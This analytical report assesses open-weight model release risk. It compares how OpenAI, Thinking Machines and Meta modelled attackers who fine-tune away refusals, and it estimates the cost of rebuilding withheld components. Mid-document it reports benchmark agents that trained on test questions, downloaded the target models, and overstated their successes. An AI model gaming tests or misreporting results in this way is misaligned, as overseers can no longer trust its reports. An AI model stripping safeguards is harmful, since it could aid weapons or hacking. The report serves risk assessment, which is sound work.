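The experiment probably used more skill and better tools than most attackers with that much money could manage. The team used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods and some internal data, and noted that assembling parts of the data took more expertise than a novice would have. The seven-figure budget is the assumed attacker's, and the team didn't report total GPU-hours for its own training runs, so outsiders can't tell whether the experiment used all of that budget or a small part of it. The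 team also set no limit on the attacker's time.

After further training that needed only slight adjustment of the settings, OpenAI's model refused almost no unsafe requests and scored about as well as before on general tests. Its safety training therefore offers little protection against anyone able to retrain it this way.

Making the model more capable was harder. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for severe risks, rates a model High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, its reasoning model rated below High. Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. The two models scored about the same on average across four outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio. Fine-tuned gpt-oss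 was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Most of its improvement came from no longer refusing and from using a web browser.

A score below o3's shows that gpt-oss was less capable than a model OpenAI had already judged to be below its High threshold, but it doesn't show how far below the threshold gpt-oss was. OpenAI had started treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology only weeks earlier, so the threshold was not far above its best models at the time.

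The extra training barely improved performance in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss outscored o3. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the team gave it hints. Training the model not to refuse made no difference because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon, which OpenAI had already tried to correct through training before the release.

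Wallace and colleagues also considered an attacker who keeps trying. From the scores they had, they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three quarters of them. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own computers might be able to make that many attempts, but someone breaking into a live system would probably be noticed long before the last one. In biology, having several copies of the model answer the same question and vote did not raise the scores.

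OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. It also considered whether the release would noticeably advance what open models can do in biology. On most of the tests, some other open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level, though the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a leading Chinese open model, on SecureBio's tests. The comparison probably overstates the added risk, since Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models.

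Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that if each new open model is slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass a comparison with its predecessors while the series climbs to a High level or beyond. They recommended measuring absolute risk as well.

The team also did not test a likely attack, in which additional pretraining restores some of the knowledge that OpenAI limited in gpt-oss. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the model's pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets. The team compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained without the halving, and found no sign that the halving had reduced gpt-oss's ability in biology. They took this as a hint that more pretraining on biology would bring no quick gains. However, the comparison covers only the halved datasets. The team listed training on the filtered documents as a possible source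 of further gains but did not estimate its cost.

### Inkling and the open models already available

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes a model that accepts text, images and sound and produces text. The company released it on 15 July 2026 with 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company explains that it did not consider Inkling one of the most capable models available, so it mainly asked whether the release would add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

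Thinking Machines ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access. One of them, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The outside testers either found nothing that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what open models already made possible, or tested the safeguards and found them no weaker than those of other open models.

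Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking tasks and remained comparable to existing open models. The company doesn't report how much compute, data or time the fine-tuning took.

As described, Thinking Machines' attack is weaker than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines trained Inkling to stop refusing, while Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also trained their model to be better at the dangerous tasks. The difference may not matter much, because in OpenAI's experiment the training aimed at hacking achieved almost nothing, and most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and using a browser. But OpenAI tested a different model a year earlier, and Inkling might respond better to specialised training.

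Inkling's ordinary benchmark scores support the company's view that it is not the strongest open model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, it scored 63.8 percent, compared with 82.7 for GLM-5.2. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 87.2 percent, compared with 91.1 for Kimi K2.6. An attacker who wanted the most capable open model would probably have downloaded one of those instead. The comparison is weakest for audio, because the model card gives no other open model's scores on its three audio tests. Thinking Machines says it considered whether Inkling's ability to process more than text, or the ease of customising it, could make harmful abilities easier to use.

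Hardware costs limit who can use Inkling at all. Uncompressed, it needs two terabytes of graphics memory, which takes 16 Nvidia H200 chips. Renting them would cost about $1,130 a day even at the lower H100 price. A compressed version runs on eight chips. Full fine-tuning would take many more.

An attacker could fine-tune Inkling through Tinker, Thinking Machines' own training service, instead of renting chips directly, but the company can monitor what Tinker customers do and revoke their access. Thinking Machines sees such services as a useful stage between selling a model's outputs and publishing its weights, because outsiders can try modifications while the developer can still intervene. It has not yet decided what evidence should be enough to move a model from one stage to the next, and says it will publish a more detailed framework with conditions for stopping.

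### The thresholds behind Muse Spark Open

In October 2026, Meta announced that Muse Spark Open had met the release thresholds in its safety framework. It linked to a model card for detailed results and said a full evaluation report would be available soon. The announcement itself doesn't describe an attacker or a budget.

Meta set out its general approach in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, introduced in April 2026. The October announcement refers to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", so the rules applied to Muse Spark Open may differ from the April ones. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* also dates from the spring and covers the original closed version. Under the April framework, Meta must update such a report if moving from a closed deployment to an open release materially changes the risk.

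The April framework covers a wider range of attackers than OpenAI did. It distinguishes states from other groups and skilled attackers from unskilled ones. Some of its scenarios involve a small cell of people with little or moderate skill, and others a well-funded group of experts. For a closed model, Meta assumes that attackers can only send it prompts. For open weights, it assumes that they can also change the model's behaviour through continued training. Meta commits to estimating the worst case essentially as OpenAI did, by training the model in dangerous fields itself. The passage that describes these attackers does not quantify or limit their compute, data or time.

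The framework is more specific about what counts as a dangerous result. In cybersecurity, Meta starts with simple hacking puzzles and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75 percent in every category, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower and needs no further tests. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates the model high-risk and moves on to realistic attacks. If the model breaks into one simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm, Meta confirms the high rating.

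Meta may still release a high-risk model if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. For biological weapons, its example of an acceptable safeguard is a model that gives safe answers to at least 80 percent of requests on one test, and to at least 40 percent when users try to trick it. These percentages mean little for open weights, because Wallace and colleagues brought the refusal rate of gpt-oss close to zero. An open model can therefore realistically qualify only if its risk is rated moderate or lower before any safeguards. If Meta applied these rules to Muse Spark Open, the model's limited capabilities must have justified the release, rather than its additional safety training.

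Meta also measures added risk against a different baseline. In its cybersecurity scenarios, Meta considers whether a model makes an attack much cheaper or faster than it would be without frontier AI, while OpenAI and Thinking Machines gave weight to whether comparable open models already existed. Under Meta's wording, a model could be too dangerous to release even if an equally capable one were already available for download. This avoids the problem of gradual increases that Wallace and colleagues described. Meta still tests comparable models, but to give context for the results.

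### The three attackers on one scale

The published assumptions compare as follows. The last column combines Meta's October announcement with its April framework.

| | gpt-oss-120b | Inkling | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | $1–10 million, or 0.34–3.4 million H100-hours | No figure | No figure |
| Data | Specialist data, some of it internal to OpenAI | Not described | Not described |
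| Skill and tools | Experts with OpenAI's own training software | Able to remove refusals | From unskilled groups to states, able to continue training |
| Time | No limit given | No limit given | No limit given |
| Attempts per hacking puzzle | 12, with an estimate for hundreds | Not stated | 10 |
| Main comparison | o3 and other open models | Other open models | A world without frontier AI |
| Published result | Below High | No material added risk | Thresholds met |

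The missing figures for Inkling can be bracketed. Fine-tuning it with LoRA on a billion tokens would take

4 × 41 billion × 1 billion ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

which would cost about $275 at the chip speed in the European Commission's example and $2,750 at a tenth of that speed. Removing refusals probably takes far fewer tokens than that, as it did in Morris's run on gpt-oss-20b. Thinking Machines may thus have tested an attack that a single skilled person could pay for, though the company could have spent much more. By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's attacker could train Inkling on at least 360 billion tokens for $1 million. Reinforcement learning would use up the money faster, because the model has to write out many attempts at each problem.

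Academic tests of tamper resistance usually give the attacker's budget in training steps and tokens. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered dangerous documents out of a model's pretraining data, so that an attacker would have to teach the model the missing knowledge instead of unlocking it. Thinking Machines cites this work as early evidence that a developer can remove dangerous knowledge without harming a model's other abilities, but cautions that a capable model might work out what the filter removed by general reasoning.

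A step is one update of the weights, so a number of steps says nothing about cost until the amount of text in each step is known:

tokens = steps × samples per step × tokens per sample

The compute is the number of tokens times the active parameters times four or six, as before. Morris's 1,500 steps would cost about $5 at the European Commission's chip speed, so a defence that survives thousands of steps may have withstood only a few dollars' worth of efficient training on a small model. The number of tokens is still useful, because it stays the same when chips get cheaper or software improves.

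The think tank RAND ranks attackers by their resources on five levels, from amateurs to the best-equipped states. It devised this scale for attackers trying to steal a model's weights, which nobody needs to do when the developer publishes them. Much of what helps a state steal weights, such as spies and the ability to break into a data centre, doesn't help it fine-tune a public model. For open weights, the scale mainly shows how widely attackers' resources vary. The attacker OpenAI assumed belongs somewhere in the middle, with far more money than a lone user but far less than a major government.

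It is reasonable to assume an attacker with more resources than a lone user but fewer than a rich state. A lone user has little money and may not know how to train a model, but there are many lone users, and they can download what more skilled people have made. Wallace and colleagues noted that people had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. A rich state could train its own model and has less need of anyone else's. The greatest additional danger probably comes from groups that can afford to modify a good model but not to build one, which is how OpenAI described its attacker.

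The budget also depends on the date. Under Meta's framework, evaluators account for the tools currently available, although the weights will remain public after better tools appear. OpenAI allowed for some progress by using methods that outsiders did not have yet. PyTorch offered software for reinforcement learning on Muse Spark Open from the day of the model's release, so by October 2026 anyone could download part of a capability that OpenAI had attributed to a sophisticated attacker in 2025. Running large models has become easier too. According to Meta, Muse Spark Open fits on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory, so a hobbyist can use it without renting chips in a data centre.

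The number of attempts allowed can change a verdict as much as the budget can. Meta's screening test allows ten per puzzle. On professional puzzles, gpt-oss was expected to reach 75 percent only after 367 attempts. A model with that record would pass a ten-attempt screen of similar difficulty, even though a patient attacker could eventually use it to solve most of the puzzles. Ten attempts is a sensible limit for modelling an intruder who must avoid notice, but not for one who can practise offline.

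### Attacks that rebuild a missing part

None of the three developers' published assessments includes an estimate of what it would cost to rebuild a withheld component. They cover an attacker who trains the released weights further and adds better tools around the model. In the earlier cases, the people who restored components often attached a new encoder, projector or decoder instead, and sometimes left the released weights unchanged.

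The omission is clearest for gpt-oss. OpenAI tested the fine-tuned model without adding vision. The Shanghai AI Laboratory team that added vision to gpt-oss-20b needed an estimated $15,000 to $150,000 of compute before reinforcement learning. That is at most 15 percent of $1 million, the smallest budget that fits OpenAI's description of the attacker. An attacker with a seven-figure budget could have paid for both the vision and the specialised training. The text-only tests can't show whether vision would have made gpt-oss more dangerous.

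Inkling leaves an attacker less to rebuild on the input side because it already accepts images and audio, and Thinking Machines included both in its safety tests. It can't produce images or speech, and the company's assessment doesn't discuss an attacker who adds those abilities. They would help little with designing a weapon but a great deal with impersonation and fraud.

Meta's framework comes closest to covering this problem. It lists new input or output modalities, such as vision or speech, among the changes that may require a new safety report if they materially increase a model's dangerous capabilities. This rule applies when Meta itself releases the changed model. The framework's description of attackers mentions continued training but not adding new parts, so an outsider could make the same change without prompting a new assessment. A developer could fairly easily add an estimate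 of what such rebuilds cost, since it has the withheld component and can measure how close a cheap substitute comes to it. It would be harder to decide whether that cost should determine if a model is released.

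## The cases compared: compute, data, skill and quality

A developer estimating what a rebuild would take can start from restorations that outsiders have published. The table compares ten of them. A dash means the published accounts give no figure.

| Missing part | What restorers started from | GPU-hours | New data | People | Time after release | Quality reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon's image output (Anole) | Whole model, image output disabled | 4 (A100) | 5,859 pictures | Four researchers | 20 days | No score |
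| The same, for better pictures (Lumina-mGPT) | The same | 5,376 (A100) | 10 million captioned pictures | Research team | – | GenEval 0.56; original 0.39 |
| Voxtral's voice encoder | Backbone, decoder, codebook | About 1 per voice, on an Apple computer | 8 seconds of speech | One author | – | Approximate; no score |
| MegaTTS 3's voice encoder | Speech model, decoder, encoded samples | – | – | One developer under a pseudonym | 4 months at most | No score |
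| Vision for Vicuna (LLaVA) | Text model, CLIP's encoder | 112 (A100) | 595,000 captioned pictures; 158,000 samples from GPT-4 | Research team | – | 85.1% of text-only GPT-4's rating |
| Vision for gpt-oss-20b | Text model, the team's own encoder | About 5,200 (H100, estimate) | 380 billion tokens | Large laboratory team | About 3 weeks | MMMU 72.6 |
| Vision for GLM-5.2 | Text model, Kimi's encoder | – | 131,072 conversations | Research team | – | MMMU 71.4 (63.6 without images) |
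| DALL-E 2's generator (Karlo) | CLIP, a published design | – | 115 million captioned pictures | Company team | Under 8 months | FID 14.43; original 10.39 |
| gpt-oss-20b's base model | Post-trained model | 768 (H200) | About 20,000 documents | One researcher | Under 2 weeks | Nobody outside OpenAI can measure it |
| GPT-2's largest version | Paper, tokenizer, smaller versions | – (about $50,000) | Rebuilt web collection | Two students, two co-authors | 6 to 9 months | Perplexity similar to the original's |

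Four rows have no GPU-hours, and the figure for gpt-oss-20b's vision is an estimate based on the amount of training data. Only three rows compare the result with a score for the original. None of the accounts says how many hours people worked, and the dates aren't enough to work this out, because a team can start late or already have a recipe, as the Shanghai team did for gpt-oss-20b.

### What drives the compute bill

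Model size explains surprisingly little of the variation in compute. As before, compute is active parameters times tokens, times two if the restorer trains only the output head and six if every weight. Anole's restorers processed about 18 million tokens, and the team that gave gpt-oss-20b vision processed about 380 billion. Chameleon has more active parameters than gpt-oss-20b, 7 billion against 4 billion, yet the vision run took about 36,000 times as much compute as Anole:

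(6 / 2) × (4 / 7) × (380 billion / 18 million) ≈ 36,000

Nearly all of that comes from the number of tokens, which depends mostly on how much of the ability the released weights already contain. Chameleon's backbone could already determine what to draw, whereas OpenAI had trained gpt-oss on no images.

Outsiders rebuilt two different things for gpt-oss-20b, so their compute can be compared without differences in model size. Morris's imitation of the base model took at most 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and adding vision took about 9 × 10²¹, over 3,000 times as much. In GPU-hours, the difference is only sevenfold, because Morris's software used his chips very inefficiently and the estimate for vision assumes an efficient run. Model size doesn't explain the bill for GPT-2 either. It is the smallest language model in the table, but the students' bill was among the largest, partly because they had to train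 every weight from scratch and partly because they used the hardware and methods of 2019.

Several cases depart from the pattern. Lumina-mGPT started from the same weights as Anole but used far more compute, because its developers wanted much better pictures. Voxtral's encoder was missing from the download, but copying a voice still took few resources, since anyone with the decoder can check whether a candidate encoding sounds right. The resources needed therefore depend on how closely the released parts determine the missing one, as well as on how much of the ability they contain. The size of the released model also sets a minimum for hardware, since training even a tiny projector for GLM-5.2 requires enough chips to hold the frozen model. Steering VQGAN with CLIP required no training, but each picture took about three minutes of computing.

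Ten successes can't establish how strong the pattern is. Restorers probably choose targets that they expect to be cheap.

### The full cost of a restoration

GPU-hours are only one part of what a restorer spends. A fuller formula is

cost = price × GPU-hours × F + data + wage × hours

where F is the compute used by all runs divided by the compute of the final one. For the project that refitted LLaVA-1.5's projector, F was between 1.13 and 1.29. For DALL-E mini it was about 6.8, since the team's experiments would have cost around $1,000 and its final run $173.

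Applying the formula to Anole requires several assumptions:

| Item | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Price per GPU-hour | $2.95 | Late-2026 H100 price; the team used older A100s |
| GPU-hours | 4 | Published |
| F | 6.8 | Assumption, taken from DALL-E mini |
| Data | $0 | Assumption; the pictures were public |
| Wage | $50 an hour | Assumption |
| Hours of work | 40 to 448 | Assumption |

Compute cost $12 for the final run and $80 including failed runs. Labour cost between $2,000 and $22,400. The low figure is for one person working for a week. The high figure is for all four authors working full time for the 14 working days between Meta's release and their own, which probably overstates the effort because they also wrote a paper and documentation in that time.

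At $50 an hour, labour costs more than the final run's compute after 14 minutes, and more than the compute for all the runs after about an hour and a half. The exact price of GPU time therefore hardly matters here. Willison (2026) quotes an account of a three-hour run on eight H100s that cost about $73, or $3 per GPU-hour, which is close to the price above. Even at ten times that price, compute would cost less than the lowest estimate for labour.

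Labour makes up a smaller share of the total in more expensive restorations. If the GPT-2 replica had also taken 448 hours of work, labour would have been 31 percent of its total cost, compared with over 99 percent for Anole. The compute bill is therefore a fair guide to the cost of retraining a whole model, but it leaves out most of the cost of finding and repairing one disabled layer.

### The recovery rate

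For any test, the recovery rate used in the earlier cases can be written as

R = (restored − released) / (original − released)

The formula also works for measures such as FID, where lower is better, because the top and bottom both change sign.

Working an example properly requires a model whose original is public. *TrainExplorer* (2026) provides one that runs in the opposite direction to Morris's project. Its developers built a system of AI agents that turns base models into assistants, and tested it on four small base models whose developers had also published assistant versions. For each test, the agents had ten hours on a single GPU, or about $30 at the H100 price. These are some of the scores, averaged over the four models:

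| Test | Base model | Agents' version | Official version | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.50 | 92.00 | 85.00 | 108% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.43 | 78.48 | 87.00 | 87% |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.49 | 30.89 | 43.32 | 63% |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 1.26 | 34.74 | 70.21 | 49% |
| Weighted average of all seven tests | 7.53 | 39.02 | 51.14 | 72% |

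For the average, the calculation is

R = (39.02 − 7.53) / (51.14 − 7.53) = 31.49 / 43.61 ≈ 0.72

The average uses weights proportional to 1 / (original − released). These cancel the denominator of each test's recovery rate, so the overall 72 percent equals the plain average of the seven separate rates, which vary widely. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, the agents' version scored 11.39 and the official one 29.17. Even if the base models scored zero, that is a recovery of at most 39 percent.

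The 72 percent figure also overstates the agents' success, because they could train a separate model for each test, while the official assistants have to handle all seven tests and everything else their users ask. A model that scores 108 percent on function calling may have lost abilities that none of the seven tests cover.

When the gap between the released model and the original is small, the recovery rate becomes unreliable. If the three scores have independent standard errors of e, then R has a standard error of approximately

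e / (original − released) × √(1 + R² + (1 − R)²)

If each score had an error of one point, the 72 percent recovery above, measured over a gap of 43.61 points, would be uncertain by about 3 percentage points. With the same errors and a gap of only two points, a recovery of 50 percent would be uncertain by about 61 percentage points, too much for the figure to be useful.

The released model's score also needs measuring, because a model without vision can still answer some picture questions correctly. GLM-5.2 scored 63.6 on MMMU without the pictures, and the restoration scored 71.4. If a withheld vision version had scored 80, the restoration would have recovered 48 percent of the missing ability. Assuming that the released model scored zero would raise that figure to 89 percent.

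Often nobody outside the company has measured the original. If the developer published a score on a standard test, as Meta did for Chameleon, restorers can use it as long as they run the test in the same way. Otherwise they can use the result from a model family whose original is public, as Morris could with Qwen3, or give a range. For example, if the released model scores 50, the restored one 65, and the original between 70 and 90, the recovery rate is between 38 and 75 percent. Where even a range would be a guess, the raw scores are more informative than a percentage. A rival model such as GPT-5-nano can't substitute for the original, because it isn't a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI withheld.

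### How published costs mislead

Most published costs cover only the final, successful run. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this can leave out by recording every attempt by four AI agents to reproduce one result from each of 100 machine-learning papers. An average run cost $12.21 in chip time and model fees, but only 73 of the 400 attempts succeeded, so each success cost $66. Someone who saw only the successful runs would probably have put the cost at about a fifth of the true figure. The ratio can't simply replace F for a single restoration, because every agent failed on some papers and more attempts might not have helped.

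A similar error arises when people who fail publish nothing. The Anole team, unusually, described its failures. The ICLR Blogposts article reports that training the whole model produced striped pictures. The team also tried to steady the training by penalising extreme scores, using 10,000 mixed examples of text and pictures, but saw no noticeable improvement. If another group had tried only these methods on Chameleon, it might have given up without publishing, and the public record would still show a restoration that took half an hour.

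Restorers also leave out inputs they got for free. LLaVA's compute figure, for example, excludes the text that GPT-4 generated for it and the training of CLIP's encoder. Volunteer work is easier to miss. In their acknowledgements, Chern and colleagues credit volunteers who were adding Chameleon support to Transformers, a widely used software library, and call that work crucial for their training code.

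Leaving out such inputs is reasonable when anyone can download them, because a later restorer won't pay for them either, but it is misleading when the next restorer might not have them. For example, an attacker whose account OpenAI has closed can't use GPT-4 to generate training data, and would need to find another teacher model or pay people to write the examples.

Restorers can make a cheap restoration look complete by choosing an easy test, showing samples instead of scores, or even training for the test. *PostTrainBench* (2026), which describes the benchmark that TrainExplorer's developers used, reports several cases of cheating. Some agents trained on the test questions, and others downloaded the finished assistant models they were supposed to build. Downloading the original would give a recovery rate of 100 percent at almost no cost.

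Restorers' own judgements of success are unreliable too. Salunkhe and colleagues had a separate language model check each run's logs and outputs. The agents reported 128 successes, but the checker judged only 73 runs successful. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes, but only ten of its runs passed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported, with 19 successes reported and 27 runs passed. Human graders largely agreed with the checker.

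Experts tend to underestimate what they know. Gokaslan and colleagues stressed the students' inexperience, but Grover's developers had already found settings that worked. Morris had to think of trying a patch, even though the patch itself was small. Readers can't learn from either account how long a less capable person would have taken.

### Studies that measured skill

In *NLP Reproducibility For All*, Storks, Yu and colleagues (2023) asked 93 students in an introductory course on language processing to each reproduce the results of one of three research papers, using that paper's published code and data. The researchers first did the work themselves and needed two hours of setup for each paper. They then sorted the students into novice, intermediate and advanced groups by programming experience and understanding of two common types of neural network.

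The students' setup times ranged from under one hour to nearly 30. More skilled students were generally faster, but the groups overlapped a great deal. The best single predictor of setup time was how well students understood the LSTM, an older type of network. Its correlation with setup time was −0.43, so it explained 18.5 percent of the variation. Good documentation, clear code and easy access to the data made more difference than skill. Students at all skill levels got results that were, on average, within 3 percent of the published ones.

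Skill may still matter for restoration. All the students were taking the same course, so the study left out people with no training and experienced engineers, and a narrow range of skill tends to weaken a correlation. The tasks were also unusually easy, since Storks and colleagues had considered 24 papers and could accurately reproduce only three within their limits on time and hardware.

The students' task is closer to repeating a restoration than inventing one. Chern and colleagues published their training scripts and tutorials, and Towards Data Science's *A Guide to Voice Cloning on Voxtral with a Missing Encoder* comes with code and notebooks. A beginner with some programming experience could probably follow either set of materials within a few days. But at the assumed wage, 30 hours of setup would cost $1,500, more than a hundred times the cost of compute for Anole's final run.

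The evidence that beginners also waste compute is less clear. In *Reproducibility Beyond the Research Community* (2022), an earlier classroom study, the least experienced students went through more trial and error and used more computing the longer they worked. Storks and colleagues found no clear difference in running time between their groups.

Starting without the original code is much harder. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, asked AI agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and scored each attempt against a detailed list of requirements drawn up with the papers' authors. They also had eight people who held or were working towards a doctorate in machine learning attempt four papers, with three people on each. Only the best attempt at each paper continued after the first week. On the three papers with a full record, the best human attempts met 41.4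 percent of the requirements, by weight, after 48 hours, and OpenAI's o1 met 26.6 percent.

o1 was ahead at first but made little progress after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day. Those agents are now old, and *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) includes newer ones, among them OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in its PaperBench tests. The human result is still informative. Even selected experts who could use AI assistants got less than halfway in 48 hours when they had only the paper to work from.

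*RECLAIM* comes closest to measuring how much each released part helps, because it groups its 100 papers by what was published with them. Where code, data and trained weights were all available, the best agent reproduced 41 percent of the papers. Without the weights, the best rate was 27 percent, and without the code it was 15 percent. Only the drop for missing code is large enough to rule out chance with reasonable confidence. For three of the four agents, missing weights made little difference.

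Weights can still matter outside this benchmark, which includes only results that take at most 96 H100-hours to reproduce. An agent therefore always had enough compute to retrain the missing model, but nobody could retrain a model like GLM-5.2 within that budget. The result suggests that when retraining takes little compute, a developer may hinder restorers more by withholding code and training details than by withholding a small component.

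Lack of compute rarely stopped the agents. They used 1,888 of the 10,208 H100-hours available. On the largest tasks they used only 6 percent of their allowance, and one attempt in 48 succeeded. The most common mistake was to write a version of the method and never check any part of it against the paper's numbers. Most successful runs used the original authors' program, which was also common among failed runs, though less so.

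Chip time made up 78 percent of the cost, which leaves less than $3 per run for the agent itself. Salunkhe and colleagues left out models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google because of their price, so the success rates are probably lower than the best available agents would achieve.

*TrainExplorer* isolates the effect of skill more cleanly, since every agent had the same chip for the same ten hours. The overall recovery rate ranged from 26 percent for OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4 to the 72 percent above. The choice of language model explains only part of the range. GLM-5.2 recovered 55 percent in Anthropic's Claude Code software and 72 percent in TrainExplorer, which supplies a library of more than 300 research papers and changes one part of the training at a time. In a separate test on the smallest base model, planning without the library lowered the average score from 37.77 to 32.51.

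### What a sound measurement would report

A developer deciding what to withhold needs to know the cost of rebuilding it at several levels of quality. Let C(q) be the lowest cost at which anyone could reach quality q. Each published restoration gives an upper limit on C at one value of q, because someone else might do the same work for less. For example, Morris's restoration used 768 GPU-hours, but efficient software might have needed fewer than two.

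Adding vision to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gives two points on such a curve. Lee and colleagues trained only a projector, which would cost about $290 at the European Commission's chip speed, and scored 64.2 on MMMU. Wang and colleagues trained all the weights and scored 76.9. If they used the same 380 billion tokens as for gpt-oss-20b, their run would cost about $125,000 at the same speed. That is over 400 times as much for 12.7 more points, though Wang and colleagues also used a larger image encoder. Quoting only one of these costs would either understate the price of a good vision model or overstate the price of a usable one.

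A full curve would start with the released model's score and include cheap attempts that partly failed. The Anole team noticed that too little training produced pictures with a visible break across the middle, such as one dinosaur above the line and another below it. Scoring those pictures would have shown how much quality the last few minutes of training added. Time can be plotted on the same axis as money. When Starace and colleagues let o1 work for 36 hours instead of 12, its average score rose only from 24.4 to 26.0 percent.

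For every point, the restorers should report the type of chip, the GPU-hours of all their runs and the number of tokens processed, so that others can recalculate the cost when prices or software change. Papers often omit this information. Salunkhe and colleagues could take the compute directly from only 20 of the 100 papers they studied and had to estimate the rest. The restorers should also list the components they downloaded, the price of any generated data, and each person's hours and experience.

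Researchers should choose the test before they start training. Salunkhe and colleagues fixed the result to reproduce, the margin for success and the compute budget before any agent started, and their checker traced each number back to the run that produced it. A restoration study could do the same and add a test with the new component switched off, along with a few tests of abilities that the training might have damaged.

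Measuring skill requires more than one restorer. Several people with different levels of experience, and several AI agents, could start from the same released files with the same budget and no contact with each other. Counting those who gave up would give a success rate at each level of cost and quality, rather than just what was spent by those who happened to succeed and publish.

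## How fast restoration gets cheaper

Released weights stay available for years, and the cost of rebuilding the missing components falls over that time. Computing gets cheaper, training methods improve, developers release better parts, more data becomes public, people package the tools, and AI automates some of the engineering. Researchers have measured the rate of change for only some of these causes, and they have rarely repeated the same restoration years apart. The longest price series is for a related task, training a language model from scratch to match the largest GPT-2.

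### The price of matching GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for 168 hours, according to Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder whom Willison quotes. At $8 per device-hour, that comes to $43,000, close to the $50,000 price of the Brown University replication. Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024) reports that in July 2024 Karpathy trained a model of the same size in 24 hours on eight H100s for $672, using a compact training program called llm.c.

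Karpathy's later project nanochat contains everything needed to build a small chatbot in about 8,000 lines of code. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, reported that 12 hours of training at about $24 an hour produced a model slightly better than GPT-2. By the end of January 2026 the training time had fallen to 3.04 hours, and in early March a switch to a public Nvidia dataset helped reduce it to 2.02 hours.

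If the cost falls from C₁ to C₂ in m months, the halving time is

h = m / log₂(C₁ / C₂)

| Run | Date | Time on eight H100s | Cost | Halving time since the previous run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown University | Late 2019 | – | $50,000 | – |
| llm.c | July 2024 | 24 hours | $672 | 9 months |
| nanochat | October 2025 | 12 hours | $288 | 12 months |
| nanochat | January 2026 | 3.04 hours | $73 | 1.8 months |
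| nanochat | March 2026 | 2.02 hours | $48 | 1.9 months |

Karpathy wrote in January that the cost had fallen 600-fold over seven years, or 2.5-fold a year, which means it halved every nine months. The two shortest intervals are poor guides to the future because nanochat was new in October 2025, and many of the improvements that followed had already been worked out in another project. Between llm.c and the January run, the cost halved about every six months.

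The meaning of "matching GPT-2" also changed. The Brown students compared perplexity. Karpathy's 2024 run matched GPT-2's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest ending for a short passage. The target for nanochat is a score above 0.2565 on CORE, which combines 22 tests. CORE is broader than HellaSwag, but a model can reach the target even if it is smaller than GPT-2 and worse at predicting ordinary web text. Part of the fall in price may therefore come from easier targets. Scoring all the models on the same tests would show how much.

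### What made it cheaper

Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, divided the fall between 2019 and 2024 into its causes. The peak speed that a dollar buys rose about tenfold, from 420 trillion operations per second for $8 an hour to 1,979 trillion for $3.44. Karpathy's run also needed only about a third as much computation, because it used better data and avoided OpenAI's many passes over the same text. Together these would bring the cost to

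$50,000 / (10 × 3) ≈ $1,670

The actual cost of $672 is lower by a further factor of 2.5, or 2.1 if the starting price is $43,000. Gundlach attributes this further drop to software that makes fuller use of the chips, but warns that some of the inputs could be off by a factor of four. Peak chip speeds are also an uncertain guide, since the H100s in the European Commission's example ran at only about a quarter of their peak speed.

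Cheaper computing has contributed little to the fall in cost since 2024. Karpathy's 2024 bill works out to $3.50 per H100-hour, and the median advertised price in October 2026 was $3.53, although actual transactions averaged less. Between July 2024 and January 2026, the computing time required fell from 192 GPU-hours to 24 on the same type of chip. Nearly all of that saving must have come from better methods and data, or from the change of target. Newer chips may offer more speed per dollar, but a measured trend since 2024 is hard to find.

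The prices also leave out the labour behind the improvements. Many of them came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to find the fastest way to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed level of text prediction on eight H100s. The evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) interviewed two frequent contributors and estimated in July that each further 1 percent gain in speed takes about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. If every 1 percent gain had taken that much work, the contest's 31-fold speed-up would represent about 340 such gains and $860,000 of labour that anyone training such a model now gets for free.

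### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to train a model of a given quality. The best-known estimate, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024, was that the compute needed for language models had halved about every eight months. They put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold.

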